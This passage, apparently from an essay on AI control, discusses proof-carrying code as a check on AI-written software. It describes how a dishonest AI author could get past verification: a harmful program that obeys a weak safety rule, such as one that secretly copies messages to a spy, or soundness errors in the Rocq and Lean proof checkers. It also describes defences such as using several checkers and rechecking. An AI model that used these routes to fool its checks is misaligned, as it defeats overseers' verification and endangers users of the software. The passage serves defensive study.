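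For the heartbeat routine, the rule might be that the program never reads past the end of a message, and the host would require a proof that 3 + *n* ≤ *L* whenever the copying starts. If someone removes the comparison before the program reaches the host, the statement the host derives from the program no longer follows, and the proof fails. The host can ignore who wrote the program, how, and why. ARIA's call for proposals, quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, applies the idea to AI: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI."

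*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes an attempt to build a whole system this way. In five weeks, one person with consumer AI subscriptions directed a fleet of AI agents that produced everything from an application to a chip design ready for manufacture. The agents' work had to pass machine checks to be accepted, though verification was stronger for some layers than for others. The author thinks AI-written work at that speed would be unusable without such checks. The author, a specialist in formal methods, does not claim that others would get the same results.

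Writing *c* for the program, *π* for the proof and *S* for the safety rule, the host accepts the program if

Check(*π*, *V*(*c*, *S*)) succeeds,

where *V*(*c*, *S*) is the statement that *c* obeys *S*. A dishonest author controls *c* and *π*, while the host controls everything else. The author's options are to find a harmful program that obeys *S*, to exploit an error in the host's model of how programs run, or to find a false proof that the checker accepts.

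A weak specification is more dangerous when the program's author is dishonest. If the specification only forbids a heartbeat routine from reading past the end of a message, a routine that returns each message correctly but also sends a copy to a spy would pass. An honest programmer is very unlikely to write that routine by accident, but a dishonest AI can search the programs the rule allows for one that does harm, just as an attacker picks the one input that triggers a rare flaw.

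Anthropic's project with Theorem gave Claude some of this freedom, because Claude both repaired the libraries and wrote the proofs. A proof that the repaired program never crashes would not reveal a repair that secretly weakened a password check. Penalties and audits, which are partial checks, helped keep Claude honest in its repairs.

### Attacks on the proof checker

The checker is a much smaller target. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker. They point to a checker for the Metamath proof system written in only 300 lines of Python. The checkers in Rocq and Lean, which most of the recent AI-written proofs use, are larger and support richer logics.

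A soundness error in a proof checker lets it accept a proof of a false statement, and one such error may be enough to "prove" any program safe. Monniaux and Boulmé's reassurance about such errors in Rocq applied only to honest developers. In 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude to search for soundness errors in Rocq and Lean, and a dishonest author could run the same kind of search.

One defence is to require several independently written checkers to accept every proof. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of knowing a usable error in each of three checkers, the chance of being able to fool all three is one in a thousand. But a single proof can exploit a different error in each checker, as Ramana Kumar showed in July with one that exploited unrelated flaws in Lean's checker and in nanoda. Independence is also hard to achieve, because checkers for the same proofs must implement the same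 logic, and their programmers may misread the same rule or rely on the same mistaken theory.

An advantage of proofs is that people can recheck them. When someone finds a soundness error, the host can correct the checker and rerun it on every proof it has accepted, which exposes any that depended on the error. Rechecking works well for unreleased software, but it may come too late if the host has already run a malicious program.
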